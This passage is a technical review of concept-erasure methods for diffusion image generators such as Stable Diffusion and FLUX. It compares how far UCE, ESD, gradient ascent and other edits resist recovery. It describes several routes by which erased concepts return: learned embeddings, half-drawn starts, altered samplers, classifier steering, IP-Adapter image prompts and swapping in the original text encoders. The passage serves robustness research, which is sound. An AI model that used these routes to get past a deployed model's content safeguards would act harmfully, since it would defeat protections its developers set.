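- **Gradient ascent** changes the whole denoiser. It takes 500 pictures of the target and runs the normal training in reverse, so that the model gets *worse* at estimating the noise in them.
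- **Task vector** first trains the denoiser to draw the target better, and then subtracts 1.75 times the resulting change from the original weights.
- **STEREO** searches for prompts that bring the target back and fine-tunes the model against them.

Over a single training step, the task vector method is equivalent to gradient ascent with a larger step size. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss on pictures of the target and $\rho$ for a small step size, one step of ordinary training gives $\theta - \rho\nabla L$. The task vector method reverses that change and scales it up, giving $\theta + 1.75\,\rho\nabla L$. The two methods diverge only over many steps, because gradient ascent recomputes the gradient as the model deteriorates.

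A ResNet-50 classifier then checked the edited models' images for the target. According to the appendix, its accuracy is aggregated over only the ten objects, and styles are measured by CLIP similarity, so the percentages below are best read as results about objects. In the last row, each of the 13 concepts was erased in turn, with the other 12 as controls.

| Test | UCE | RECE | ESD-x | ESD-u | Task vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
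|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the target | 4.4% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Prompt altered by a search | 26.8% | 7.2% | 21.0% | 16.6% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Learned embedding | 71.2% | 58.2% | 65.9% | 31.8% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Original model draws the first 5 of 50 steps | 42.7% | 36.5% | 37.8% | 32.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Original model draws the first 10 of 50 steps | 62.1% | 45.4% | 54.8% | 36.9% | 6.1% | 21.2% | 3.2% |
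| Added noise, best of 24 images | 21.9% | 13.0% | 30.7% | 27.7% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Inpainting | 69.1% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 68.5% | 66.8% | 63.8% | 61.7% |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 60.4% | 52.8% | 52.2% |

These figures come from the May 2025 preprint. Paper Notes' *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, an independent summary of the version published at NeurIPS, matches the preprint on every figure it repeats.

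When the prompt uses the concept's plain name, all seven methods look successful, and the best and worst differ by less than five points. With a learned embedding, the gap is 70 points. Each embedding was trained on 100 pictures for 3,000 optimisation steps, which supplies a lot of outside information about the target. Yet the same procedure recovered almost nothing from the model after gradient ascent. So a learned embedding can't make every model draw a golf ball, and what it recovers after UCE depends a good deal on what UCE left in place.

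In this comparison, UCE used the empty prompt as its anchor instead of a related concept such as "sphere". If the edit works perfectly, "golf ball" produces the same signal as no prompt, so the guidance difference is zero and the edited model falls back on its unconditional estimate. The experiment is therefore a fairly good test of what that estimate can do. (The appendix also lists 200 fine-tuning steps for UCE, but UCE involves no training, so that line probably belongs to ESD.)

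### Finishing a picture that someone else began

In the completion test, the original model runs the first five or ten of 50 steps and the edited model runs the rest. UCE's detection rate rises from 4.4% to 42.7% when the original model runs five steps, and to 62.1% when it runs ten. The original model reaches 78.0% when it runs all 50, so five steps are enough to bring UCE to more than half of that rate. In one example, Van Gogh's style returned in a UCE model after a five-step start.

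After five steps, the latent shows little more than a rough outline of the ball, and noise still hides the dimples. On Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, the picture has a weight of about one eighth in the latent at that point and about one fifth after ten steps, while the weight of the noise is still close to one. The noise in different cells is independent, so averaging over a patch of 16 by 16 cells reduces it to a sixteenth of its strength, while a broad shape keeps its full strength. At that scale, the outline after five steps is about twice as strong as the noise. The edited model then has to turn this outline into a golf ball.

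The outline in this test already reveals the concept, so the numbers don't measure how often an edited model would draw a golf ball by itself. But every method starts from pictures begun by the same original model, and after gradient ascent, the model finishes only 1.1% and 3.2% of them as recognisable targets. The difference between 1.1% and 42.7% has to come from the edited weights.

RECE makes the division between text and image especially clear. Compared with UCE, it cuts the success of altered prompts from 26.8% to 7.2%, a reduction of almost three quarters. In the five-step completion test it only gets from 42.7% to 36.5%, a reduction of about one seventh. This is roughly what to expect from a method that looks for more text vectors to block and never touches the layers that work on the image. (By CLIP score, RECE does slightly worse than UCE after five steps, 28.8 against 27.7. The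 preprint gives RECE the same CLIP score after ten steps, so one of the two values may be a copying error.)

STEREO shows a similar pattern, although it fine-tunes the model and resists far better overall. It is trained against prompts that try to bring the concept back, and these rarely succeed. A five-step start brings the target back in only 3.2% of the images, but a ten-step start does so in 21.2%.

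A more serious weakness of the completion test is that the edited model still receives the original prompt, which includes the target's name. If UCE leaves part of the signal in "golf" or the end-of-text positions, that remainder can combine with the outline, and guidance will amplify it. Repeating the test with an empty prompt would separate the prompt's contribution from the outline's.

### ESD-x and ESD-u

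The two versions of ESD come closest in the comparison to a controlled experiment on where to edit. Lu and colleagues trained both for 200 steps with the same learning rate and objective, and varied only which layers they trained.

Moving the training out of the cross-attention lowers the rate at which learned embeddings recover the concept from 65.9% to 31.8%. The ten-step completion rate falls from 54.8% to 36.9%. Both drops are much larger than the standard deviations, which are about three points. The five-step rates, 37.8% and 32.5%, are too close to conclude much from, and the test with added noise gives 30.7% and 27.7%.

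So an edit confined to the cross-attention does leave more behind, at least with this objective. But ESD-u is still much closer to ESD-x than to gradient ascent in most rows, even though it can change nearly all of the layers that turn an outline into an object. I suspect the objective matters more here than the location. ESD compares noise estimates for the target's name, so a network can satisfy it by learning to respond differently to that name. Gradient ascent trains on noisy pictures of the target and makes the model worse at denoising them, which is the ability the completion test relies on.

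### How much does the added noise prove?

The next probe uses the original prompt and no outside picture. It adds more random noise than usual at each denoising step, so that the latent may reach a region where the edited model still draws the target.

In an ordinary step of the DDIM sampler, part of the new latent's noise is predicted and part is fresh. If the fresh part has variance $\sigma^2$, the predicted part has variance $1-\bar\alpha-\sigma^2$, and the total is the $1-\bar\alpha$ that the denoiser expects. The probe multiplies the fresh noise by a factor $\eta$ and adjusts the predicted part only partially, which gives a total of

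$$(1-\bar\alpha-\eta\sigma^2) + \eta^2\sigma^2 = (1-\bar\alpha) + \eta(\eta-1)\,\sigma^2 .$$

With $\eta$ above one, the latent is noisier than the denoiser's step count implies, and the denoiser has more room to change its course.

After UCE, the target appeared in 21.9% of the images this produced. But each of these images is the best of 24, chosen by CLIP for its similarity to the target. If the target appeared in 4.4% of ordinary images and the 24 attempts were independent, about 66% of sets of 24 would include at least one image of the target ($1-0.956^{24}$). Real attempts aren't independent, since some concepts come back often and others never do, but selection alone could account for the whole increase. Testing this would require a comparison with the best of 24 ordinary images, chosen the same way, which is missing.

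A small appendix table, more informative than the headline result, compares the probe with two standard samplers that add the usual amount of fresh noise. With these samplers, the classifier found the target in 18.3% and 16.9% of UCE's images, so the extra noise and the selection together added only four or five points. For ESD-u, the gain was larger, from 13% or 14% to 27.7%. The usual 4.4% for UCE comes from deterministic sampling, so it seems a user could see several times as many erased objects just by switching to another standard sampler. A developer who checks an edit with only one sampler might easily miss this.

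The preprint also sketches a proof that added noise gives an erased concept a probability above zero. The proof assumes that the edited model retains traces of the concept, which is the point in dispute. The conclusion is also very weak, because Gaussian noise gives almost any picture some tiny probability, including pictures of things a model has never seen.

### Steering with a classifier

The published version of the paper adds a stronger probe. Lu and colleagues describe training a small classifier to recognise the target in noisy latents, then shifting the latent at every step in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence. According to Paper Notes, this brings back the target in 45.6% of UCE's images, and in 75.6% when combined with added noise. The second figure is close to the unedited model's 78.0%.

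| Method | Classifier | Classifier and added noise |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| RECE | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| ESD-x | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| Task vector | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.7% | 4.1% |

The classifier was trained on many examples of the target, so it adds information that doesn't come from the prompt. It can push the latent toward something round and white, as the prompt normally would. But again the same kind of help has very different effects in different models, and almost none after gradient ascent. The task vector's 30.2% is surprising because that model had resisted learned embeddings and half-drawn pictures. Evidently it could still draw the target to some extent, though those tests didn't reveal it.

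### Why inpainting tells so little

In the inpainting test, the model receives a picture of the target with a square missing from the middle and fills in the gap. The classifier recognises the target in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results across the seven methods, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. Taken at face value, this would mean that none of the methods erases much of the target, including gradient ascent, whose recognition rate is below 7% in every other test of the target.

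The classifier is probably recognising the intact part of each picture. The missing square measures 225 by 225 pixels in a picture of 512 by 512, so it covers 19% of the area, and the classifier also receives the other 81%. A church with a blurred middle still has a roof and a tower, and a classifier may well recognise it with no help from the model. Running the classifier on the pictures with the gap left blank would have shown how much of the 60-odd percent came from the intact part alone.

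Lu and colleagues also computed CLIP scores for the filled-in square alone, which is a better measure. The unedited model scores 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. These scores separate the methods, but in a different order from the other tests, with ESD-u ahead of gradient ascent. Another problem is that a model can continue the dimples at the edge of a gap by extending a texture, without representing a golf ball. For example, the task vector model filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*, but the real painting's swirls surrounded the gap.

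### What replaces the concept

In the last experiment, Lu and colleagues gradually strengthened the erasure and generated 25 images from each target concept's name at each strength. They measured how far the centre of the images' CLIP embeddings had moved from the original concept. The distance grew steadily with gradient ascent and the task vector, and the images tended to settle on one replacement. With both versions of ESD, the distance levelled off and the replacements varied widely. They take this as support for their division of erasure methods into those that steer the model away from a concept and those that destroy the concept.

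The shape of these curves may have a simpler cause. ESD trains toward a fixed noise estimate, so further training should change the model little once it gets there. Gradient ascent has no such end point, because the loss on the target's pictures can always go higher, and the task vector can be scaled up indefinitely. The three methods also have no common unit of strength, so whether a curve is straight or bent depends partly on how the horizontal axis measures each one.

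Images generated after gradient ascent match the target's name more closely by CLIP score than those generated after UCE (24.3 against 22.4), even though the classifier detects the target less often after gradient ascent. This would make sense if gradient ascent leaves the text's direction intact and the model draws the nearest thing it still can, perhaps another kind of ball.

### The price of a thorough edit

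Gradient ascent is the most thorough of the seven methods in most of these tests, but it also does the most damage to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognises those concepts in 52.2% of images after gradient ascent, compared with 75.0% after UCE. Lu and colleagues give no value for the unedited model on unrelated concepts, but these come from the same list as the targets, so the unedited model's 78.0% on the targets is a reasonable substitute. Measured against that figure, recognition falls by about three points with UCE, 18 with the task vector, 25 with STEREO and 26 with gradient ascent.

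Lu and colleagues had already tried to limit the damage by running gradient ascent for only 60 steps, and only ten for springer spaniels and garbage trucks, because longer training is known to ruin the rest of the model. Some of the low detection rates must still reflect general deterioration, since a model that can draw only half of what it is asked for will also fail to draw some of its targets. But deterioration can't be the main reason, because the model still draws unrelated concepts in about half of the images and its target in about one in a hundred.

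Not all of the "unrelated" controls are clearly unrelated to the target, since they include Picasso when the target is Van Gogh. There are also only 12 controls, each with ten images per edited model. These results don't show whether gradient ascent on golf balls also worsens images of tennis balls or eggs. Damage is most likely there, because the layers that draw a curved white surface presumably draw it for all of these objects.

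Still, the amount of damage that comes with more thorough erasure varies. ESD-u halves the recovery by learned embeddings compared with ESD-x and scores only 0.9 points lower on unrelated concepts, which is within the margin of error. The task vector matches STEREO against learned embeddings, does much better after a ten-step start and scores almost eight points higher on unrelated concepts, but it is worse against added noise and classifier steering. Each method is tested at only one strength. A milder gradient ascent might preserve more of the model but let more of the target return. Without results at intermediate strengths, it is hard to say whether any method is better than the others or just erases more and does more damage.

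## Do image prompts and reference images pass the edit by?

A user who wants a golf ball can show the model a picture of one instead of typing its name. According to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), which describes a model that generates and edits images, Midjourney popularised this approach for styles, and developers commonly implement it with an add-on called IP-Adapter. A cross-attention edit acts directly on the picture's information only if that information passes through the edited key and value matrices, and most kinds of visual input don't pass through them.

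### How an image prompt enters Stable Diffusion

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, wanted Stable Diffusion to accept pictures as prompts without any change to its own weights. Their add-on works in four steps:

1. A CLIP image encoder, the counterpart of the text encoder, turns the picture into a single vector.
2. A small trained network turns this vector into four image tokens of 768 numbers each, the same length as a text vector.
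3. Each of the 16 cross-attention layers gets a second key matrix $W'_K$ and a second value matrix $W'_V$, which apply only to the image tokens.
4. The layer computes attention over the text as before, computes it separately over the image tokens, and adds the two results.

The output at image position $p$ is therefore

$$o_p = \sum_{i=1}^{77} a_{pi}\, W_V x_i \;+\; \beta \sum_{j=1}^{4} b_{pj}\, W'_V y_j ,$$

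where the $x_i$ are the text vectors, the $y_j$ are the image tokens, and $\beta$ is a strength that the user sets. The weights $a_{pi}$ come from comparing the query $q_p$ with the text keys $W_K x_i$. The weights $b_{pj}$ come from comparing the same query with the image keys $W'_K y_j$.

UCE replaces $W_K$ and $W_V$, which occur only in the first sum. The second sum has its own softmax, so its weights add up to one regardless of the text, and the 77 text positions take no attention away from the image tokens. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the picture's contribution along with the text's, because Ye and colleagues remove both conditions in the pass without a prompt.

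The two sums use the same query matrix, and once added they pass together through the layer's output matrix, the convolutions, the self-attention and the feed-forward layers. An edit to the text matrices can therefore still affect the second sum indirectly. If "golf ball" now produces the signal for "sphere", the image features change, and so do the queries that later layers compute from them.

This influence nearly disappears when the text prompt is empty. Ye and colleagues leave the text empty and set $\beta$ to one when they want the picture alone to guide the result. The first sum then contains only the empty prompt's keys and values. If an edit leaves those unchanged, every layer computes the same output as in the unedited model, so both models produce the same image from the same noise and reference picture. Plain UCE doesn't guarantee that the keys and values stay unchanged, since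 the empty prompt's vectors may overlap with the target vector, but Weng and colleagues' results with empty prompts suggest that the change is small.

When the prompt does name the golf ball, the text steers the image toward a sphere while the picture steers it toward a golf ball, so the result presumably depends on $\beta$.

### Why one adapter fits many models

Ye and colleagues trained the adapter on about 10 million image-caption pairs, with all the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 frozen. The adapter's 32 new matrices are the same size as the 32 that UCE replaces, so they account for 19.2 million of its roughly 22 million trainable weights. To speed up training, Ye and colleagues started the new matrices as copies of the original text matrices. The adapter therefore contains copies of the matrices that the edit overwrites, though a million training steps have changed them.

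The trained adapter also works on other models from the same family without further training. Ye and colleagues attached it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and to three community models fine-tuned from version 1.5. One of these specialises in anime, and it produced anime images from the image prompts. The adapter evidently supplies a description of the content, and the model's own layers determine much of how it looks.

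An edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 should be an easy case by comparison, since UCE changes only 2.2% of the denoiser's weights and none of the weights used in the image term. The developer who publishes the edited model cannot control adapters that others have already released.

### Where other visual inputs enter

Some image prompts do pass through the edited matrices. Two earlier add-ons, the style adapter of T2I-Adapter and the global controller of Uni-ControlNet, convert the picture into extra vectors and append them to the text vectors, so both go through the same key and value matrices. UCE shifts the extra vectors, like any other input, according to their overlap with the target vector, so it may partly block a golf ball that arrives this way.

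IP-Adapter's image prompts bypass the edited matrices because they have their own. Ye and colleagues built these separate matrices because they thought the text matrices would lose details that only a picture contains. They compared several methods on 5,000 photographs from COCO, using CLIP to measure how closely the output resembled the reference. IP-Adapter scored 0.83, Uni-ControlNet 0.74 and the T2I-Adapter style add-on 0.65. These systems differ in other ways, but in a test with matched training, separate matrices also gave better example images than appended vectors.

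| Visual input | Where it enters | Does it pass through the edited matrices? |
|---|---|---|
| Image features appended to the text | The existing cross-attention | Yes |
| IP-Adapter | New key and value matrices in each cross-attention layer | No |
| Image-to-image and inpainting | The latent, before the denoiser's first layer | No |
| ControlNet | A second copy of part of the denoiser | No |
| Reference tokens | The sequence of image tokens | The model has no separate cross-attention |

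In image-to-image generation, the sampler starts from a finished picture's latent $z_0$ with noise added:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon .$$

The user chooses how much noise to add to the picture. The output stays close to the picture if the user adds little noise, but only broad shapes remain if they add a lot. The edited matrices affect what the denoiser does next, but the ball's outline is already in the latent. Lu and colleagues similarly gave their edited models half-drawn images to finish.

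ControlNet guides the layout of an image with an input such as an edge drawing or a depth map. It freezes the original denoiser and trains a copy of its encoder half, the part that shrinks the grid. The copy processes this input and adds its results to the frozen model's features. An edge drawing of a golf ball might show the rim and some of the dimples, but not the colour or the material.

The copied half has its own cross-attention layers, which also receive the text prompt. In a ControlNet trained on the original Stable Diffusion, these layers apply key and value matrices to "golf ball" that later edits to the main denoiser haven't changed. The name can therefore influence the image through the ControlNet, alongside the drawing. How much this contributes is unclear, because ControlNet's training rewards following the layout and the frozen model can supply most of the content.

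FLUX.1 Kontext converts a reference image into tokens and places them in the same sequence as the tokens of the image it is generating. The attention layers can then copy a shape, texture or style from the reference. Such a model has no separate text cross-attention for UCE to edit, so adapting the edit would require working out which of the shared layers to change.

### Tests on edited models

Weng and colleagues tested a closed-form edit with a reference image by generating from the image's inverted latents. They tried an empty prompt, which mostly tests copying, and the prompt "image", which names no object but allows guidance to have an effect. When they used the edited model for both inversion and generation, the target concept still appeared in more than 70% of images for each of UCE, ESD and Receler.

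Weng and colleagues point out that the noise in ordinary image-to-image generation can overwrite details, which inversion methods are meant to prevent. The rates they got with inversion are therefore probably higher than a user would get by adding random noise to the same picture. Their comparison also doesn't include a model that never learned to draw the object.

The claim that a picture gets past a closed-form edit with IP-Adapter is based on the adapter's architecture, which shows that the edit doesn't change the image branch. Ye and colleagues show that the adapter transfers between models, but they weren't studying erasure, and none of the models they used had an erased concept. We therefore can't tell from the architecture or their results how often a recognisable golf ball would appear at a given strength, or how much a prompt that now means "sphere" would interfere.

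### Did the golf ball come with the reference?

If an edited model draws a golf ball from a photo of one, the result may depend more on the photo than on what the model learned in training. Pham and colleagues ran two controls to test the same possibility for learned embeddings. In one, they compared concepts that probably appeared often in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data with concepts that were probably absent from it. In the other, they trained two small models from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and left one digit out of the second model's training data. In both experiments, learned embeddings worked much worse when the model had little or no training on the concept.

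These controls don't carry over to IP-Adapter. A learned embedding is 768 numbers that an optimiser fits to an unchanged model. An adapter brings 22 million weights of its own, trained on pictures that probably included golf balls, and also the reference picture. A suitable control would need four steps:

1. Train two versions of a small image model on the same data, but remove every golf ball from the second version's data.
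2. Train an image adapter for each version, again without golf balls. An adapter fits only models from its own family, so the two versions can't share one.
3. Erase golf balls from the first version with a closed-form edit.
4. Give both models the same golf-ball photos with an empty text prompt, and count the golf balls in the results.

If both models draw golf balls equally often, the reference photo is enough to explain why they appear. If the edited model draws them much more often, it is using something it learned from golf balls in training. Testing both models with photos of other objects would check whether one adapter is worse than the other.

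An easier version of this test would use existing models. Lu and colleagues' gradient ascent model comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the public adapter fits it, and learned embeddings recovered almost nothing from it. If that model drew golf balls from image prompts as readily as a UCE model, the picture and adapter would probably be supplying most of what is needed. If it failed while the UCE model succeeded, the layers that UCE leaves unchanged would be the likelier source. But gradient ascent also damages unrelated concepts, so this test would be less clean.

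The amount of information in the reference also matters. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an inverted latent contains 16,384 numbers, laid out spatially like the picture, which is enough to rebuild it in detail. IP-Adapter's image encoder reduces the picture to one vector of 1,024 numbers, which describes the content and style but can't specify every dimple on a golf ball. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their images resemble the reference but don't closely reproduce its particular subject. The denoiser has to fill in the missing details, so a convincing golf ball from IP-Adapter would be better evidence of what the model has retained than one from an inverted latent.

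They also tried a 16-token version that takes in finer features of the picture. It followed the reference more closely but also picked up its spatial layout, which can make the results less varied. This makes it less useful as a probe, because the closer the output is to the reference, the less it shows about the model.

### Erasing with pictures as well as words

One response is to use pictures during the erasure, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) do with Co-Erasing in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*. They generate pictures of the target with the original model, 200 for a church or 50 for Picasso's style. They then fine-tune the whole denoiser with ESD's objective, feeding in the pictures through an IP-Adapter branch and the target's name as text. The branch is needed only in training, so the finished model has the same architecture as before.

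A picture of a church also contains trees and sky, and erasing those would damage the model. Li and colleagues therefore add a refinement step that compares the picture with the word "church" and keeps what matches. Taken literally, the step's formula returns a weighted mixture of the word's vectors, and the picture only sets the weights, which makes it less clear how much purely visual information gets through.

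The table shows how often each type of test brought the target back after erasure with Co-Erasing, ESD and, where the paper reports it, UCE.

| Target | Method | Prompts about the target | After a search for better prompts | Learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso | UCE | 54% | 90% | 90% |
| Picasso | ESD | 10% | 68% | 76% |
| Picasso | Co-Erasing | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Church | ESD | 14% | 60% | 82% |
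| Church | Co-Erasing | 0% | 6% | 16% |
| French horn | ESD | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| French horn | Co-Erasing | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| Parachute | ESD | 4% | 54% | 66% |
| Parachute | Co-Erasing | 0% | 6% | 20% |

Every figure is a multiple of two, which suggests about 50 prompts per target, so small differences mean little. The improvement over ESD is far too large for the sample size to matter. General image quality was about the same as ESD's for three of the four targets and better for the parachute.

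It is less certain that Co-Erasing's results come from its use of pictures. AdvUnlearn, which trains against altered text prompts and uses no pictures, did nearly as well against searched prompts, with 2% for Picasso and 6% for both churches and French horns. Co-Erasing's advantage was clearest against learned embeddings, with 16% for churches compared with 36% for AdvUnlearn.

Li and colleagues also argue that adding more words to a text-only erasure soon stops helping. Their numbers for an unsafe concept don't quite support this. With ESD, the success rate of searched prompts fell from 76% with one word to 58%, 38% and finally 30% with ten words, with little loss of image quality. The rate was lower still with Co-Erasing, at 17%, so pictures did help.

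All these tests use text or learned embeddings. Li and colleagues list no measure that gives the finished model an image prompt, even though they had a suitable adapter. Co-Erasing should resist image prompts better than UCE, because its training changes the shared layers while a picture of the target is present. But it trains on a refined version of the picture, and a user's adapter would supply the unrefined one.

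Erasing a concept with reference images can also remove too much. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Text Prompts* that a model may learn to suppress the shape, pose or setting in those images and then lose the ability to generate unrelated things that look similar. The usual quality checks on COCO captions are unlikely to reveal this, since most of the captions have little to do with the erased concept. They therefore propose a separate measure for things that resemble the target or appear in similar settings. For golf balls, that might mean testing whether the model can still generate eggs, ping-pong balls and golf courses.

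The paper's own method, TICoE, feeds in the reference images through the latent instead of an adapter. It resizes each reference latent to three scales, passes the results through a small transformer and adds the output back to the latent during fine-tuning. For text, it trains on random mixtures of several descriptions, such as "gothic church" and "ancient stone church", instead of a single name.

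### Editing the adapter or checking the picture

A developer could also apply UCE's formula to the adapter. The edit would replace $W'_K$ and $W'_V$ so that image tokens from golf-ball pictures produce the outputs for pictures of plain spheres. The algebra is the same, but choosing the vectors is harder. A name produces fairly similar text vectors across sentences, whereas pictures of golf balls differ in lighting, background and viewpoint. With four tokens per picture, 200 pictures supply 800 vectors. Each vector has only 768 entries, so the 800 can't all be linearly independent, and an exact match for all of them is generally impossible. A least-squares edit would find a compromise, but it would probably worsen the results for pictures of other round white objects.

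Even a perfect edit to the adapter would protect only the edited copy. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can attach the original adapter instead. A company that hosts both the model and the adapter has more control, because users can't replace either.

A hosted service can also check the reference image before generation starts. The same golf ball classifier can be used whether the image will enter through an adapter, the latent or a sequence of tokens. It may well miss a small ball in the corner of a photo, or an edge drawing of one meant for ControlNet. Like an output filter, it doesn't stop users who have the weights.

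Weng and colleagues' countermeasure, which replaces part of the latent with noise, checks during generation instead. It uses cross-attention maps for the target's name to find the region to replace. With inverted latents and an empty prompt, it reduced the target's appearance by 58 percentage points for ESD and 52 for Receler, but only 41 for UCE. UCE's smaller gain may come from the edit itself. According to the paper's pseudocode, the maps in this setting come from the edited model, where the target's name no longer produces its old keys. (The main text has them come from the unedited model, which would rule this explanation out.)

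*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) includes an image-editing procedure for flow-matching models, which predict a direction of movement for the latent instead of its noise. At each step, the procedure compares the model's predictions on the current latent for the target's name and for an anchor concept. The difference gives a direction from the target to the anchor, and the procedure measures how far the planned change to the image already points that way. It then corrects the change using a threshold and a strength setting. Because the procedure works on the model's output, it can act on a concept whether it came from the source image or the text.

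However, it needs a model that still links the target's name to the concept. If an earlier edit has already made "golf ball" produce the same prediction as "sphere", the difference between the two predictions is close to zero and gives no usable direction. A developer who wanted both protections would have to keep an unedited copy of the model to compute the direction.

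## What changes in models without a separate cross-attention layer?

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a transformer as the denoiser. Its input is a single sequence of text tokens and image tokens, with one image token for each small patch of the latent. Each block computes attention over the whole sequence, so image tokens still attend to text tokens, but text tokens now also attend to image tokens.

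### Joint attention

In the notation used so far, $x_i$ is the vector at text position $i$ and $h_p$ the vector at image position $p$. Zhou and colleagues write out joint attention for both models with one set of query, key and value matrices for text and another for image tokens. At any position $r$, in the text or in the image, the result is

$$o_r = \sum_{i \in \text{text}} a_{ri}\, W_V^{\text{text}} x_i \;+\; \sum_{p \in \text{image}} a_{rp}\, W_V^{\text{image}} h_p ,$$

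where one softmax over both kinds of token sets all the weights $a$. Cross-attention has only the first sum, and computes it only for image positions.

The block processes $o_r$ further and adds the result to the vector at position $r$, so at a text position, $x_i$ changes. Kumar and colleagues describe this as the main difference from U-Net models, in which the text vectors stay fixed throughout denoising. Each denoising step starts again with the encoder's output, but from the second block on, the vector at "ball" depends on the partly denoised image as well as the prompt.

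This undermines the UCE formula, which relies on fixed text vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, one target vector $c$ works for all 32 matrices because every layer receives the same text vectors. In a joint-attention model, the text matrices in the tenth block receive a vector that depends on more than the prompt. If a developer uses the encoder's output as $c$ in every block, the edit targets inputs that the later blocks never receive. SPEED and any other closed-form edit that relies on fixed text vectors have the same problem.

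### How an erased concept can return to its own position

Suppose an edit removes the golf ball from the vector at "ball", but another text position still holds half of the original signal. Suppose also that there is one image position, and that in each block every position adds a tenth of what the other two hold. In a model with cross-attention, the signal at "ball" would stay at zero. With joint attention, it is 0.05 after one block, 0.105 after two and about 0.17 after three. In the first block, all of the added signal comes from the other text position. From the second block on, some also comes from the image position.

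Real attention weights depend on the content, so a trained model may refill the position much faster than this or hardly at all. Two experiments on unedited models suggest how far the signal spreads. Zhou and colleagues found that zeroing the values at the content words in FLUX did not reliably remove the target. But in *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) zeroed the attention from every position to the target word in Z-Image Turbo, a newer generator with six billion weights, and the target disappeared from their example images. It should have survived if other positions had held a strong copy of the signal.

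The same method reduced the share of images showing an unsafe concept from 83.2% to 21.8%, so the concept was still reaching some images. It also failed when the target's name was slightly misspelled, because it has to find the word in the prompt first. The two models have different text encoders, which may explain part of the disagreement. A more direct test would erase the target at only one position and measure how much of it returns there, block by block.

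### More encoders, more entrances

Stable Diffusion 3 uses two CLIP text encoders and T5. It joins the two CLIP vectors at each position and puts the T5 vectors after them, so the words "golf ball" enter the text sequence twice, in two different encodings. It also takes a pooled vector from each CLIP encoder, which summarizes the prompt and comes from the end-of-text position. A small network combines these vectors with the noise level and uses the result to scale and shift the features in every block.

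FLUX takes its text sequence from T5 alone and uses CLIP only for a pooled vector that summarizes the whole prompt. The denoiser therefore never receives CLIP's individual vectors for "golf" or "ball". The pooled vector doesn't pass through any key or value matrix of its own, so an edit to the attention matrices can't block it.

Kumar and colleagues ran into this problem in both models. They had to change both the layer for the pooled vector and the layer for the text sequence to suppress a concept effectively. In Infinity, a generator that predicts an image piece by piece instead of denoising it, changing the sequence layer was enough.

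### Editing the text before it reaches the denoiser

Because the text vectors change, one option is to edit earlier, while they are still fixed. For FLUX, Zhang and colleagues edit the embedding layers of the text encoders, where each token gets its first vector, before the position vectors and self-attention. If "ball" already means "sphere" at this point, no other word, padding position or pooled vector can copy the original meaning from it.

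They erased the same ten objects as in their Stable Diffusion tests, using prompts that named the object. The classifier recognised the target in 90.6% of images before the edit, 23.9% after UCE and 1.0% after Double Projections. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 2.2 and 0.6 points. (The paper's text gives 23.9 points for UCE's loss on the other classes, but that is the figure for the targets.)

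UCE's results varied widely around its average. It reduced five objects to zero but left golf balls at 76%, gas pumps at 73% and churches at 63%. The last-token rule could again explain the result for golf balls, but not for churches, since "church" is a single word. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a linear edit may not fully capture the geometry of a flow-matching model. The penalty $\lambda$ could also be responsible. CLIP's raw token embeddings are much shorter than its output vectors, so the same penalty leaves more of the old signal.

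An edit to the embedding layer is probably weak against learned embeddings, whichever formula is used to compute it. A made-up word adds a new row to the embedding table. If the edit changes only the old rows, the rest of the model is the same as before, so an embedding trained on the original FLUX should work almost as well in the edited one. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, by contrast, UCE blocked many of the embeddings that Weng and colleagues had trained on the unedited model. Anyone with the weights can also undo the edit by swapping in the original text encoders.

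Kumar and colleagues edit one stage later, between the encoders and the denoiser. Their method, BLOCK, replaces the layer that adapts the text vectors to the denoiser's width. The replacement is a *transcoder*, a wider network trained to reproduce the layer's output while using only 32 of its features for each token. They find the features that are active for the target's tokens and redirect them to the output for an empty token. The change applies at every position, so it can also redirect a trace of the target in a neighbouring word if the trace activates the same features.

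They tested BLOCK against UCE and LocoEdit, a closed-form edit limited to a few layers. They used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to check for the target. Their tables give the percentage of images without the target, so the table below subtracts those figures from 100 to show the percentage that still contain it.

| Model and target | Unedited | LocoEdit | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
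| Stable Diffusion 3.5, styles | 62.1% | 58.5% | 38.2% | 30.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, objects | 94.3% | 62.1% | 15.6% | 32.0% |
| FLUX, styles | 31.8% | 33.6% | 32.6% | 11.4% |
| FLUX, objects | 95.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% |

In the paper, unedited FLUX draws the requested style in only 31.8% of images, so UCE had no measurable effect on styles despite its 67.4% removal accuracy. On objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE suppresses the target about twice as well as BLOCK but harms other objects more.

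LocoEdit's weak results fit the idea that a concept can reach the image through many layers. Its usual search for which layers to edit assumes fixed text vectors, so Kumar and colleagues instead switched off three neighbouring layers at a time and edited the three that, when switched off, most weakened the match between image and prompt. The objects meant to be erased still appeared in more than 60% of images. But the layers that matter most for prompts in general may not be the ones that matter for a particular object, so this result doesn't prove that the objects came through the unedited layers.

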